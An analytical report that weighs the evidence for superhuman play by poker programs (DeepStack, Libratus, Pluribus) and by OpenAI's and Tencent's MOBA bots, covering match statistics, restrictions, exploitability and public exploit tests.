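But AIVAT can't correct for weak or half-hearted opponents. Two of the 11 finishers lost about 1,000 mbb/hand, more than they would have lost by folding every hand, which should not happen to a professional playing seriously at a familiar game. Most participants also had little incentive to play well, since anyone who fell well behind had no realistic chance of a prize. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who developed the rival program Libratus, point out that these professionals were not specialists in heads-up no-limit poker.

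The match is strong evidence that DeepStack would typically beat professionals of this kind under these incentives. It didn't show how DeepStack would do against the best specialists, and DeepStack's larger margin doesn't mean it was a better player than Libratus.

### Libratus, January 2017

Libratus played stronger opponents, for more money and over more hands. Kim and Les returned, with Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay replacing Polk and Li. In their paper *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm call all four top-ten specialists. Each player was guaranteed $20,000 of the $200,000 prize pool, and the remaining $120,000 again depended on how far each finished ahead of the worst performer. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days, in mirrored pairs. When a player went all-in before the last card, the organisers divided the pot according to each side's average result over all the cards that could still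 come, which reduced the role of luck a little further.

Libratus won by 147 mbb/hand. One can check this against the chip count:

147 mbb × 100 chips per big blind = 14.7 chips per hand

14.7 chips × 120,000 hands = 1,764,000 chips

*Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the total as 1,766,250 chips, which agrees after rounding. The university's later article, *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017), gives the margin as 14.7 big blinds "per game", which is a hundred times too large. The correct unit is big blinds per hundred hands, as in the report by Communications of the ACM.

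Brown and Sandholm report that the win was significant at the 99.98% level, which fits the other figures. If 77 mbb/hand was the 95% threshold, the standard error was 77 / 1.96, or about 39 mbb/hand, and the win was 147 / 39, or about 3.7 standard errors from zero. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large in either direction about 0.02% of the time. Brown and Sandholm caution that this treats the hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match. Even if the true standard error were 50% larger, the win would still be significant.

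The result is much less certain for each individual professional. Les lost 880,087 chips, Chou 522,857, McAulay 277,657 and Kim 85,649. Each played 30,000 hands, so Kim's loss comes to 29 mbb/hand. The standard error for a quarter of the hands is at least double the 39 mbb/hand for the whole match, so Kim's result is well within the range of luck. Libratus finished ahead of all four, as its developers say, but the match doesn't show that it was a better player than Kim.

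The organisers set playing conditions that favoured the professionals, so that a win for Libratus would be convincing. The players chose their own hours and breaks, and they could think for as long as they liked. Every evening they received records of the day's hands, including the cards Libratus had folded. They could study these together, using any software and outside help, and they coordinated tests of Libratus's possible weaknesses. They could also look for clues in how long Libratus took to act, while the program ignored their timing.

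Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* reports that online professionals normally play with a display of statistics about their opponent, which the players in this match did not have. McAulay said that without it they could not tell whether Libratus was really folding less or they were "being paranoid". This was a real disadvantage, though the nightly records must have made up for some of it.

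The restrictions matter more for the full-task claim. Each hand had only two players, and both started it with 200 big blinds. In a poker tournament, stacks grow and shrink, and a player with few chips left has to play differently. Resetting the stacks makes every hand a fresh sample of the same game, which helps with measurement but leaves out the need to adapt to changing stacks. Brown and Sandholm do note that 100 big blinds, another common stack size, would have been easier for the program because it makes the game smaller.

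Sandholm told the university that the best AI had overtaken the best people at "strategic reasoning with imperfect information", which would include negotiation and military planning. The algorithms may well be useful in those areas, as they don't depend on the rules of poker. But the match tested only one game, with exact rules and a known set of possible cards, so it didn't show that the AI's advantage would transfer to other tasks.

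### One strategy, or a strategy and its repairs

Before the match, Libratus computed a "blueprint" strategy by playing a simplified version of the game against itself. After each simulated hand, it compared what different actions would have earned and shifted towards the more profitable ones. During the match, once a hand reached the third betting round, it solved the rest of that hand in much finer detail.

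The third part repaired the program's strategy overnight. Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets in the early rounds, as Claudico had, and the professionals probed this weakness with unusual bet sizes. Each evening the program looked for first-round bets that they had used often and that were far from any size in its blueprint. It typically computed responses to three of these on a supercomputer and added them to its strategy. By the end of the match, Libratus was using these repairs in about half of its hands.

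The professionals therefore never played against one fixed strategy for more than a day. The final score measures the combined performance of Libratus's strategy and the process for repairing it. That may be the right way to judge whether such a system can compete with experts, provided that the repair process would also run in practice. The score is weaker evidence about the strategy Libratus started with, or about any single version of it.

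The course of the match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the repairs helped. After the sixth day the professionals were only about 50,000 chips behind. They then tried re-raising with every hand, which went badly, and they never recovered. If they played the same number of hands each day, Libratus won about 14 mbb/hand over the first six days and about 204 over the other fourteen. That difference is about 2.2 standard errors, which would normally count as significant, but splitting the match at day six exaggerates it because that was the professionals' high point. The failed re-raising plan, fatigue and luck may explain much of the rest. Kim told Engadget that he had made "a lot of big mistakes" near the end.

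A cleaner test would have switched at random between an unchanged version of Libratus and the repaired one, without telling the players which they faced. The difference between the two win rates would have measured the value of the repairs. The unchanged version would also have given the professionals a fair chance to use what they had learned the day before.

Brown and Sandholm stress that the repairs did not target particular people. Libratus used its opponents' bets to decide which gaps to fill, but it computed responses that should hold up against anyone. The professionals changed their bet sizes almost every day to stay ahead of the program, and in doing so they were in effect testing it for gaps.

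### Pluribus and the six-player table

Pluribus could play against more than one opponent. In its main experiment in 2019, it played five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The experiment lasted 10,000 hands over 12 days, and the professionals shared $50,000 according to their results. That was far too few hands for a raw chip count to show much about skill. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the experiment among the landmark uses of AIVAT, a method for reducing the effect of luck on results.

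After the correction, Pluribus won 48 mbb/hand with a standard error of 25, which is 1.9 standard errors above zero. Its developers reported a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test, which tests only whether the program was winning. A two-sided test, which also tests whether it was losing, would give about 0.055, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Claudico's loss was also about 1.9 standard errors from zero, so the evidence that it was worse than its opponents is about as strong as the evidence from this experiment that Pluribus was better than its own. Yet Claudico's result became known as a statistical tie and Pluribus's as superhuman play. In another Pluribus experiment, five copies of the program played against one professional at a time, also for 10,000 hands in total, and won 32 mbb/hand with a standard error of 15. Together, the two Pluribus results make luck an unlikely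 explanation.

### Winning a match and being hard to beat

All these margins are averages against particular people, whereas exploitability concerns the worst possible opponent. To define it formally, write u(σ, τ) for the average winnings per hand of a strategy σ against an opponent's strategy τ. Then:

exploitability(σ) = v* − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

The first term, v*, is the best result any strategy can guarantee against every opponent. The second is the result of σ against the opponent best suited to beat it. In heads-up poker the players alternate positions, so neither has a lasting advantage and v* is zero. Exploitability is then the average amount per hand that the most damaging opponent would win against σ. A strategy with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium strategy, and nobody can expect to profit against it.

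Being hard to exploit is different from beating people. In rock-paper-scissors at one dollar a game, a player who chooses at random, with equal odds for each option, has zero exploitability. A player who always chooses rock loses a dollar every game to an opponent who always chooses paper. But when the random player meets the rock player, they break even on average, so no number of games between them would show which strategy is safer.

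The guarantee applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. At a six-player table, several opponents can together make a player lose money even if that player follows an equilibrium strategy, so Pluribus could not have had this guarantee.

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly for heads-up limit hold'em because fixed bet sizes keep the game to about 10¹⁴ decision points, few enough for a computer to work through every possible reply to a strategy. In 2015 the University of Alberta's program Cepheus essentially solved this game, using more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. Its exploitability was just under 1 mbb/hand, a fiftieth of a sizable professional margin. This showed, without a match, that even a perfect opponent could win almost nothing from it on average.

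No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so an exact calculation is out of reach. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to set a lower limit instead. Their method, local best response, is a simple poker player with access to the other program's strategy. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of private cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
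2. After each of the program's actions, look up how often it would act that way with each pair of cards, and update the probabilities.
3. For each possible reply, calculate the average winnings on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards.
4. Choose the reply with the highest average, and fold if none is better than folding.

The assumption in step 3 is crude, and a perfect opponent would do better. But local best response plays legal poker, so the most damaging opponent could win at least as much on average. The average winnings of local best response are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

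Lisý and Bowling used local best response to test several programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. All of them lost more than 3,000 mbb/hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs had played each other to margins of less than 24 mbb/hand. The ranking was also misleading, because Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but lost more to local best response, about 4,000 mbb/hand compared with about 3,300 for Act1. Researchers later found a similar gap between match results and exploitability in Go when they trained adversarial policies, which are programs built only to beat one fixed opponent.

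DeepStack did far better on this test. Every version of local best response that Moravčík and colleagues tried lost to it by at least 350 mbb/hand. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacked the gross errors of earlier programs, but it doesn't prove that no opponent could beat it. Lisý and Bowling had also tested a program that distinguished every possible hand but used only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 mbb/hand to this program when limited to the same sizes, even though an exact calculation showed that a perfect opponent would win 90 mbb/hand in that restricted game. With 56 betting options, local best response won 2,403 mbb/hand.

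Libratus has no comparable figure for the full game because Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability only in smaller versions of poker. In one of these, calculating a new response to each unexpected bet, instead of rounding the bet, cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb/hand. For the full game, the best evidence about Libratus's worst case is that four experts searched for a weakness for 20 days and found none that lasted. They had strong incentives and good records to study, but they could not see the program's probabilities, which local best response uses, and Libratus was closing gaps in its strategy while they searched.

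## OpenAI's Dota 2 matches against professionals

Dota 2, a team video game made by Valve, has rules that take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, while the rules of Go and poker fit on a few pages. OpenAI never had a program that could play the whole game. It started with a small part of the game in 2017 and added more over the next two years, so each match tested a different version of both the game and the program.

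### How the game works

In Dota 2, two teams of five play on a square map, with bases in opposite corners. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other base, and a game usually takes about 45 minutes. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards each base along three lanes guarded by towers. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

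OpenAI left some features out of certain matches. Players normally place wards to watch distant parts of the map, and they can fight Roshan, a powerful neutral creature, for valuable rewards. A courier carries items from the shop to the heroes, and the enemy can kill it. Some items and abilities give a player extra units to control, including illusions, which are copies of a hero. In serious games, the teams also draft their heroes, taking turns to choose ones that work well together and against the other team.

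OpenAI Five, the program for the five-player game, chose its actions with a neural network and did no search while it played. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, 7.5 times a second, the network received about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game and returned an action, such as an attack or a move, and a target. Five copies of the network ran at once, one for each hero.

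The network learned by self-play. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions, so that it would still be able to beat other styles. Since a win comes only after thousands of actions, OpenAI also rewarded the program for what people generally consider good play, such as gaining gold and damaging towers.

### One hero each, August 2017

OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played a much smaller version of the game, with one player on each side and both using the same hero, Shadow Fiend. According to Synced (2018), a player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. The program beat the Ukrainian professional Dendi 2–0 on the main stage of The International, Dota 2's world championship.

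OpenAI's announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), described wins over top professionals "under standard tournament rules". The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) objected that the circumstances were very limited and did not apply in real competitions. Both descriptions have some basis, since a few tournaments include one-against-one games but professionals mainly play five against five. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI as a Dota 2 bot* pointed out that the program could play only one kind of game, a match between two Shadow Fiends.

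The 1v1 format also suited a computer. Shadow Fiend depends on accurate timing and placement of attacks, and the program could react in 67 milliseconds. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, argued that limiting actions per minute wouldn't make much difference, because a player controls only one hero. The program's advantage came from precise movement and exact health readings, which counted for more in a game with no teammates and much less long-term planning.

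OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the results of the week's private games. The program beat Arteezy, whom OpenAI called the top overall player, 10–0, and Sumail, the top one-against-one player, 6–0. But OpenAI was changing the program almost daily. When the professional Pajkatt won a game by buying an unusual item early, OpenAI added that purchase to the training. Sumail also played the previous day's version, which had beaten Arteezy 10–0, and won two games out of three, so the announcement's statement that the program was undefeated against him is true only of the newer version.

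Members of the public found ways to beat the program at the same event. OpenAI had already turned to the five-player game.

### The benchmark match of August 2018

In June 2018 OpenAI Five played a heavily restricted five-against-five game. Both teams had to use the same five heroes. There were no wards, Roshan, invisibility or extra units, and each team had five couriers that could not be killed. Under these rules the program beat several amateur teams and won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team. OpenAI gave the program's average reaction time as 80 milliseconds and acknowledged that this was faster than a human's.

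For a public benchmark match on 5 August, OpenAI lifted the bans on wards, Roshan and invisibility. The teams could now draft different heroes from a pool of 18. OpenAI also slowed the program's reactions to 200 milliseconds. The five invulnerable couriers remained, as did the bans on extra units and a few items.

The opponents were five players at about the 99.95th percentile, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI Five won the first two games in under 25 minutes each and lost the third. The third game differed from the first two in who chose the heroes.

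In late June, OpenAI had added an output to the network that estimated its chance of winning from any point in a game. In the draft, the program used this estimate as follows:

1. For each of the 11 million possible pairs of teams, OpenAI created an artificial opening frame and recorded the estimated chance of winning.
2. At each turn of the draft, a search worked through the possible choices and the opponents' best replies.
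3. The program took the hero with the best result if the opponents replied well.

After the first game's draft, the program's estimated chance of winning was 95%, although the teams looked about even to human observers. After the second game's draft, it was 76.2%. For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the program's heroes, and they chose a bad combination. OpenAI (2018) reports that the estimate before play began was 2.9%. It rose to 17% at one point, but the program lost after nearly 36 minutes.

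In one afternoon, with the same program and opponents, the choice of heroes changed the program's estimated chance of winning from 95% to 2.9%. Those figures came from self-play, so they describe how the program would fare against a copy of itself playing the other team's heroes. Three games are too few to show whether the estimates were accurate for play against people, but the side with the higher estimated chance won each time. The size of the drop suggests that the draft can almost decide a game.

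The restricted hero pool makes the first two wins harder to interpret. The program chose its heroes well, which is a real part of Dota 2, but its opponents had little experience with that pool. The restriction also spared the program from learning the other heroes and left few enough combinations for it to check every possible pair of teams in advance, which gave it a nearly complete reference table for the draft.

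### The losses at The International, August 2018

Two and a half weeks later, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International in Vancouver. It lost first to paiN Gaming, one of the 18 teams at the tournament, and then to a group of Chinese star players. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

Three conditions had changed since the benchmark: the opponents were much better, a third party had set the line-ups, and each team had one courier that could be killed instead of five invulnerable ones. The five couriers had let the program keep sending healing items to its heroes, so they could attack almost without a break, whereas in the normal game a badly hurt hero has to retreat. Many observers felt that the earlier games hadn't looked like real Dota 2.

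OpenAI had started training with the single courier less than a week before, but didn't think the change had caused the losses. A private match on 9 August supports that view, because the program had lost two of three games to the professional team Team Secret with a draft and several couriers still in place. Better opponents could apparently beat it even under the old rules, although three games are a small sample.

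The table follows OpenAI Five through its main matches. Most of the results come from the list that Berner and colleagues published.

| Date | Opponents | Choice of heroes | Couriers per team | OpenAI Five's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five very strong players, four of them with professional experience | Draft from 18; audience chose the program's heroes in game 3 | Five, invulnerable | 2–1 |
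| 9 August 2018, private | Team Secret | Draft | Several | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | Set by a third party | One | 0–2 |
| October 2018 to February 2019, private | Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance | Drafts, set line-ups and identical teams | One | 10–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Draft from 17 | One | 2–0 |

### The win over OG, April 2019

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five played a best-of-three match in the San Francisco Bay Area against OG, the team that had won The International in 2018. OpenAI described the rules as similar to those of the games the program had lost in Vancouver. The program won both games, in 38 and 21 minutes.

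The rules still differed from those of a professional tournament. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* lists the restrictions as a pool of 17 heroes and a ban on summoned units and illusions. Ramadani noted in *OpenAI next TI champions?* that the draft format also differed from the usual one.

According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose an unorthodox line-up for the first game because the team thought OpenAI Five coped badly with early ambushes and unpredictable play. After OG picked its first hero, the program's estimate of its own chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. OG may have misjudged an unfamiliar hero pool, or it may have had a plan that a network trained on its own games could not evaluate. OG later picked Riki, a hero that people and the program played very differently.

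OpenAI attributed the improvement since Vancouver mainly to more training. The program had used eight times as much computation and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. It won 99.9% of games against the version that had lost in August. OpenAI (2019) admits that this figure favours the newer program, because the older one had trained on an earlier release of the game.

The match against OG proves little by itself, since two straight wins are consistent with a true win rate as low as 22%. The private results are more informative, because from October 2018 onwards the program won all 12 of its listed games against four professional teams. If those were independent games by a single version, the lower bound on its win rate would be about 78%. That is only a rough guide, because OpenAI kept training the program throughout and some of the private games used identical teams or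 fixed line-ups.

On the day of the match, the writer gwern raised a common criticism in an online discussion, asking whether OpenAI had fixed the program's weakness in long games or had only made its early attacks so strong that OG couldn't test it. All five losses in the table lasted more than 35 minutes. But two of the wins against Team Lithium lasted over 48 minutes, so by October the program could win long games against at least one professional team. We can't tell from the times alone whether it came from behind in those games.

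### What the final version saw and controlled

Berner and colleagues give two limits on the game that the final version played:

- It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes.
- Players could not use the items and bonuses that let one person control several units for a time, such as Manta Style and Illusion Rune.

The program also didn't make all of its own decisions. OpenAI's staff wrote fixed rules for buying items, choosing which items to keep ready for use, ordering the heroes' ability upgrades, and controlling the courier. Berner and colleagues believe the program would eventually have played better without these rules, but they kept them because they thought it was already superhuman. They may have been right about its strength, but the matches didn't test whether the network could decide what to buy, which is an important part of Dota 2.

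The network received game data instead of a screen image. OpenAI tried to include only information that a human player could also obtain, and it left out a few small things that people can see. However, a person has to move the view around the map and click on units and menus to get this information, while the program received all of it at once, at every step.

The program took five to eight frames to react to a surprising event, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the program received frames in groups of four. The event could happen in any frame of a group, and the program then needed another four frames before its response took effect.

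Berner and colleagues compare this with a typical human reaction time of about 250 milliseconds. They took that number from a study of first-year medical students and say that reliable data on Dota 2 professionals are hard to find. Professionals may well be quicker than medical students in a laboratory. But people in such an experiment know what to wait for, and Berner and colleagues point out that reacting during a real game probably takes longer.

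The program had at most a modest advantage in average reaction time. Its combination of that speed with full access to the data may have mattered more. A player looking at one part of the map can't respond in a quarter of a second to an event in another, whereas the program's delay was the same everywhere in its visible area and for all five heroes.

OpenAI maintained that these differences did not introduce "significant bias" into the comparison with people. It used game data because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because producing images for every training game would have required many times the resources. Those are good reasons for the design, but they don't show that the bias was small. OpenAI had better evidence from 2018, when it raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and saw no sign of a change in how it played. The company attributed the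 program's strength to teamwork and coordination. Irpan also thought that the program's control in the matches against OG looked like that of a very skilled person, and no longer superhuman.

OpenAI published no experiment that measured how much the data feed helped the program. Berner and colleagues write that the program had a very fine sense of when a badly hurt hero could risk attacking. Either good judgement or exact knowledge of every hero's health would give that impression. OpenAI could have helped to separate the two by repeating the private matches with the program limited to the part of the map a person would have on screen.

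### Seventeen heroes out of 117

Seventeen heroes are about 15% of the full pool, but the restriction removed far more than 85% of the possible games. To count the line-ups, choose five heroes for the first team and then five of the remaining ones for the second:

17 heroes: C(17,5) × C(12,5) = 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896

117 heroes: C(117,5) × C(112,5) ≈ (1.68 × 10⁸) × (1.34 × 10⁸) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶

Here C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five heroes from n. The full game has about 4.6 billion times as many line-ups as the restricted one.

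The 45,000 years of training comes to roughly 530 million games at 45 minutes each. That would be enough to play every line-up from the 17-hero pool about a hundred times, but only about one in 40 million of the line-ups possible with all 117 heroes.

Even so, the ratio exaggerates how much harder the full game is. A program that has learned what each hero does needn't practise every combination, just as AlphaGo could play well in Go positions it had never seen. OpenAI reported two results on how well its method coped with more heroes, and they seem to conflict.

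OpenAI's attempt to enlarge the hero pool before the OG match was less encouraging. Training had slowed very little when the pool grew from 5 heroes to 18, and OpenAI expected the same for larger pools. It spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, but the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the added heroes and wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level in time. OpenAI went back to the smaller pool and also dropped the hero Lich because an update had changed his abilities.

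One player in 20 reaches the 95th percentile, while one in 2,000 reaches the level of the team at the benchmark match. So with about eight extra heroes, the program went from beating professional teams to playing those heroes like a good amateur.

OpenAI had not found out why. It suggested that the network might be too small, that training might need better opponent matching, or that the new heroes needed more time to catch up with those the program had already mastered. If the last explanation is right, the result is better evidence about adding heroes late than about large pools in general.

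The more encouraging result is an experiment in the paper by Berner and colleagues. They trained separate programs from scratch with pools of different sizes and compared how quickly each reached a given level. With 80 heroes, early training ran at about 0.8 times the speed of training with 17. They inferred that a program with the larger pool could reach a similar level with about 20% more training. (A speed of 0.8 actually implies 25% more, since 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.)

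That is a surprisingly small slowdown, but the experiment had two limitations. It covered only the very early stages of training, and Berner and colleagues warn that the slowdown could get worse later. The test games also used only the five heroes in the smallest pool. This made the comparison fair, because every program had practised with those five, but the experiment didn't measure how well the program played the other 75.

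Both results can therefore be right. The 25-hero attempt is more relevant to the full-task claim because it concerns high-level play with the added heroes.

### Was it superhuman?

Berner and colleagues conclude that the win over OG demonstrates "superhuman performance on a difficult task". Elsewhere in the paper, they caution that one match against the champions doesn't prove that the program broadly understands what human players might try. OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days in April 2019 partly for that reason.

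One criticism concerned the choice of opponent. Irpan noted that OG was no longer widely considered the best team, and that the site GosuGamers rated it about 11th at the time. He didn't think this mattered much, because the program had also beaten other professional teams and he saw no reason it couldn't beat the highest-rated ones with enough further training. The 12 straight wins make his view reasonable.

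The more serious problem is that no human player specialized in the 17-hero version of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played. A commenter in gwern's discussion pointed out that professionals train for the full game. The best strategies with 17 heroes may be quite different, and working them out would have taken a lot of effort that no tournament would reward. OpenAI Five, meanwhile, had spent most of its training on roughly this pool of heroes. OG also may not have treated the match as seriously as a tournament.

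Another commenter argued that the pool of 17 heroes left out those needed to counter OpenAI Five's style. The program tended to group its heroes and attack together. The usual counter is to send fast heroes around the group to destroy undefended towers. If the commenter was right, the restriction simplified the game and also removed some of the opponents' best options.

OG's captain, N0tail, said after the match that his team would surely win at least one game in five, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. A similar prediction had been wrong in 2017, when the first three professionals to lose to the one-against-one program all agreed that Sumail would work out how to beat it. He then lost 6–0 to the newest version. But N0tail's prediction was reasonable to test, and 50 games against a fixed version would have been much better evidence than the two they played.

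By early 2019, OpenAI Five would usually beat a professional team at the restricted game if the team had not practised for it. Calling the program "superhuman" suggests something stronger, that people couldn't match it at that game even if they worked at it, and no professional team had the chance to try. OpenAI Five could not play the full game. Gwern rightly warned against concluding that its method never could, since many people had been just as sure after 2017 that the one-against-one method would not extend to teams of five. But this warning concerns what further work might achieve, and OpenAI retired the program from competition after the OG match and the public games.

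### Larger pools in Honor of Kings

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent worked on the problem of the hero pool in Honor of Kings, another MOBA (a game in which two teams of heroes fight over bases). *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises the 17-hero limit and describes a program that could play 40 of the game's 101 heroes. After the draft, the normal rules applied, and players could buy any item.

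The Tencent team first tried OpenAI's approach of training on randomly chosen line-ups. With 20 heroes this worked, though slowly. With 40, the program had still not settled after 480 hours and was 400 Elo points below the target level, a gap that implies an expected score of only 0.09. The researchers then split the training into stages:

1. They divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and trained programs on fixed line-ups within each group.
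2. They trained a single network to imitate all of these specialist programs.
3. They continued training that network on random line-ups from the whole pool.

Tencent's staged training method took 336 hours and succeeded. Training on random line-ups had failed at 40 heroes, which gives some reason to doubt the optimistic forecast by Berner and colleagues, although Tencent was working with a different game and a different training system. The success of the staged method suggests that OpenAI's difficulty with 25 heroes was a solvable training problem. With more than 200 billion possible line-ups, searching the whole draft was no longer practical, so Tencent's program chose heroes using a tree search guided by a neural network, much as AlphaGo chose its moves.

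Professional teams played the 40-hero program every week for ten weeks in early 2020. The researchers encouraged them to use their best heroes and try different strategies, and the program won 40 of the 42 matches. It responded in 193 milliseconds and averaged about 80 commands a minute, almost the same as top players. In a later public test open only to highly ranked players, it won 97.7% of 642,047 matches.

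These tests partly address the objection to the OG match, because the professionals could come back with new ideas and had far more games to try them in. But they were still drafting from only 40% of the game's 101 heroes. When the paper came out, Tencent was still training a program for all of them.

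## When the public played OpenAI's Dota bots

The professionals who faced OpenAI's one-against-one program in August 2017 played at most ten or so games each, and one of them, Sumail, called it "unbeatable" after losing to it during the week of The International. Visitors to that tournament played more than 1,000 games against the program, which OpenAI set up at the venue for people to try to beat any way they liked. According to htxt (2017), Valve offered 50 prizes for a win, each a set of decorative items for the hero Shadow Fiend, and visitors had claimed all 50 by the end of the night. Dot Esports noted that the winners were not professionals.

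### Three ways to beat the 2017 program

People needed two kills or a destroyed tower to win, and OpenAI sorted the methods that worked into three types:

- **Creep pulling.** The player approached the program's creeps just as they appeared, so that they chased the player instead of marching down the lane. After several rounds of this, dozens of creeps were following the player around the map. The program's tower, left without their support, eventually fell.
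- **Early speed.** The player began by buying two cheap items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, which gave a large advantage in movement speed. That was enough for a quick first kill, and the player then had to use the head start to get a second.
- **Early blasts.** The player hit the program with three to five of Shadow Fiend's ranged attacks in quick succession at the very start. This took a lot of skill. The people who managed it had matchmaking ratings, Dota 2's own measure of playing strength, of 6,000 to 7,000, when 58% of players were below 3,000.

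The early blasts are arguably good play, but creep pulling is an exploit in the strict sense. A player who knows that the program won't respond sensibly can use it without playing Dota 2 better than the program. One prize winner told other players on Reddit that the general strategy was to take the first tower, which avoided having to win a fight.

Self-play had not prepared the program for this because its opponents were copies of itself, and the copies didn't lead crowds of creeps around the map. They also bought only from a few dozen item sets that OpenAI had approved. Pajkatt's win earlier that week also relied on something missing from self-play. The program was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never seen an opponent own a magic wand so early, and it misjudged the fight when Pajkatt tempted it into one and then healed himself with the wand.

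Self-play removed weaknesses that copies of the program exploited in each other. Two days after Pajkatt's win, OpenAI noticed that a new version was losing a lot of health at the start of each game because it had learned to bait its copies into attacking too aggressively. With more training, the program learned to counter the bait, and the problem went away. Creep pulling was probably harder to discover by trial and error, because it helps only after a player has kept it up for a long time.

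OpenAI had dealt with the magic wand separately, but it recognised that handling each trick this way wouldn't be enough for the five-player game, where strange situations are a normal part of play. It therefore varied the heroes and purchases at random when training OpenAI Five, which Berner and colleagues considered necessary for coping with the variety of human strategies.

Players seem to have taken longer to beat the 2017 program without a trick. In the lecture slides *Open AI Five*, Kollortz (2019) dates the first win by a professional through normal play to 7 September, almost four weeks after the match against Dendi. Pajkatt and Sumail had beaten earlier versions.

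### OpenAI Five Arena, April 2019

On the day OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI announced a public test to find out how far the program could be exploited or "otherwise be reliably beaten". OpenAI already knew that clever strategies worked against its one-against-one program, but didn't know whether any would work against OpenAI Five. The match against OG could not settle this question about the program's worst case.

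The test, OpenAI Five Arena, ran for about 78 hours, from the evening of Thursday 18 April to midnight on Sunday 21 April. Anyone could register to play against the program or alongside it, and a public leaderboard recorded the results. Matches used the restricted pool of 17 heroes. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the program did not learn during the event, so every team faced the same version and could repeat whatever had worked. The poker professionals who played Libratus never had that advantage for more than a day.

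Players understood their advantage. Sputnik International's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019) quoted one during the event as saying, "They are not learning, but we humans are." Vice described players sharing what they knew about the program's weaknesses on Reddit and the chat service Discord. Before the Arena opened, Irpan (2019) predicted that somebody would find a trick, because the number of challengers would matter more than their skill.

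It took 459 games and a little over six hours for a team to beat the bots. By the end, 3,193 teams had played 7,257 competitive games, and the bots had lost 42 of them to 29 teams.

### What the 99.4% measures

OpenAI's headline figure was a 99.4% win rate. OpenAI Five won 7,215 games, but in 3,140 of them, 43% of all games played, the human team left before the end. OpenAI Five never abandoned a game, so OpenAI counted all of these as wins. Berner and colleagues explain that people often left when they were losing, sometimes right after a bad draft, and that a small number probably left for technical or personal reasons.

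| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games the program won, including abandoned ones | 7,215 / 7,257 | 99.4% | How often it won if leaving counts as losing |
| Games the program won, among those played to the end | 4,075 / 4,117 | 99.0% | How often it won when the other team stayed |
| Teams that won at least once | 29 / 3,193 | 0.9% | How many teams managed a win in the games they played |
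| Longest winning streak by one team | | 10 games | Whether anybody could beat it repeatedly |

If every team had stayed to the end, the program's win rate would probably have been between 99.0% and 99.4%. It would have been 99.4% if the human teams had lost every game they left, and 99.0% if they had won those games as often as the ones they finished. The lower figure overstates their chances if they mostly left when they were behind. The correction is small, but using the lower figure raises the program's loss rate from 0.6% to 1.0%.

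A more common mistake was to treat the 99.4% as a share of people rather than of games. GamesBeat made it in the headline *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) said the program had beaten 99.4% of all challengers, and even Berner and colleagues write "99.4% of human players" at one point. The error makes little difference here, because 99.1% of the teams never won. But if a few weak teams had played thousands of games, the program could have had the same win rate while losing to most of the teams it met.

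The three percentages in the table don't measure whether the program was exploitable. Someone who found an exploit on the last evening could win every game from then on and hardly change the average.

### Who won

The first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. The game lasted about 45 minutes, and Alpha Red finished with 34 kills to the program's 24.

The players who beat the bots were generally very strong. GamesBeat counts 115 people who won competitive games against the program. Their average matchmaking rating was 6,500, and 63% of them held Immortal, the game's top rank. OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile.

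The teams that won at least once also played more games than average. They won 24% of their games, according to GamesBeat. Since they won 42, they must have played about 175, or six per team, compared with an average of 2.3 for all teams. Some of that difference is to be expected, because a team that plays more often has more chances to win once. But it also fits the idea that people needed several games to work out the program's weaknesses.

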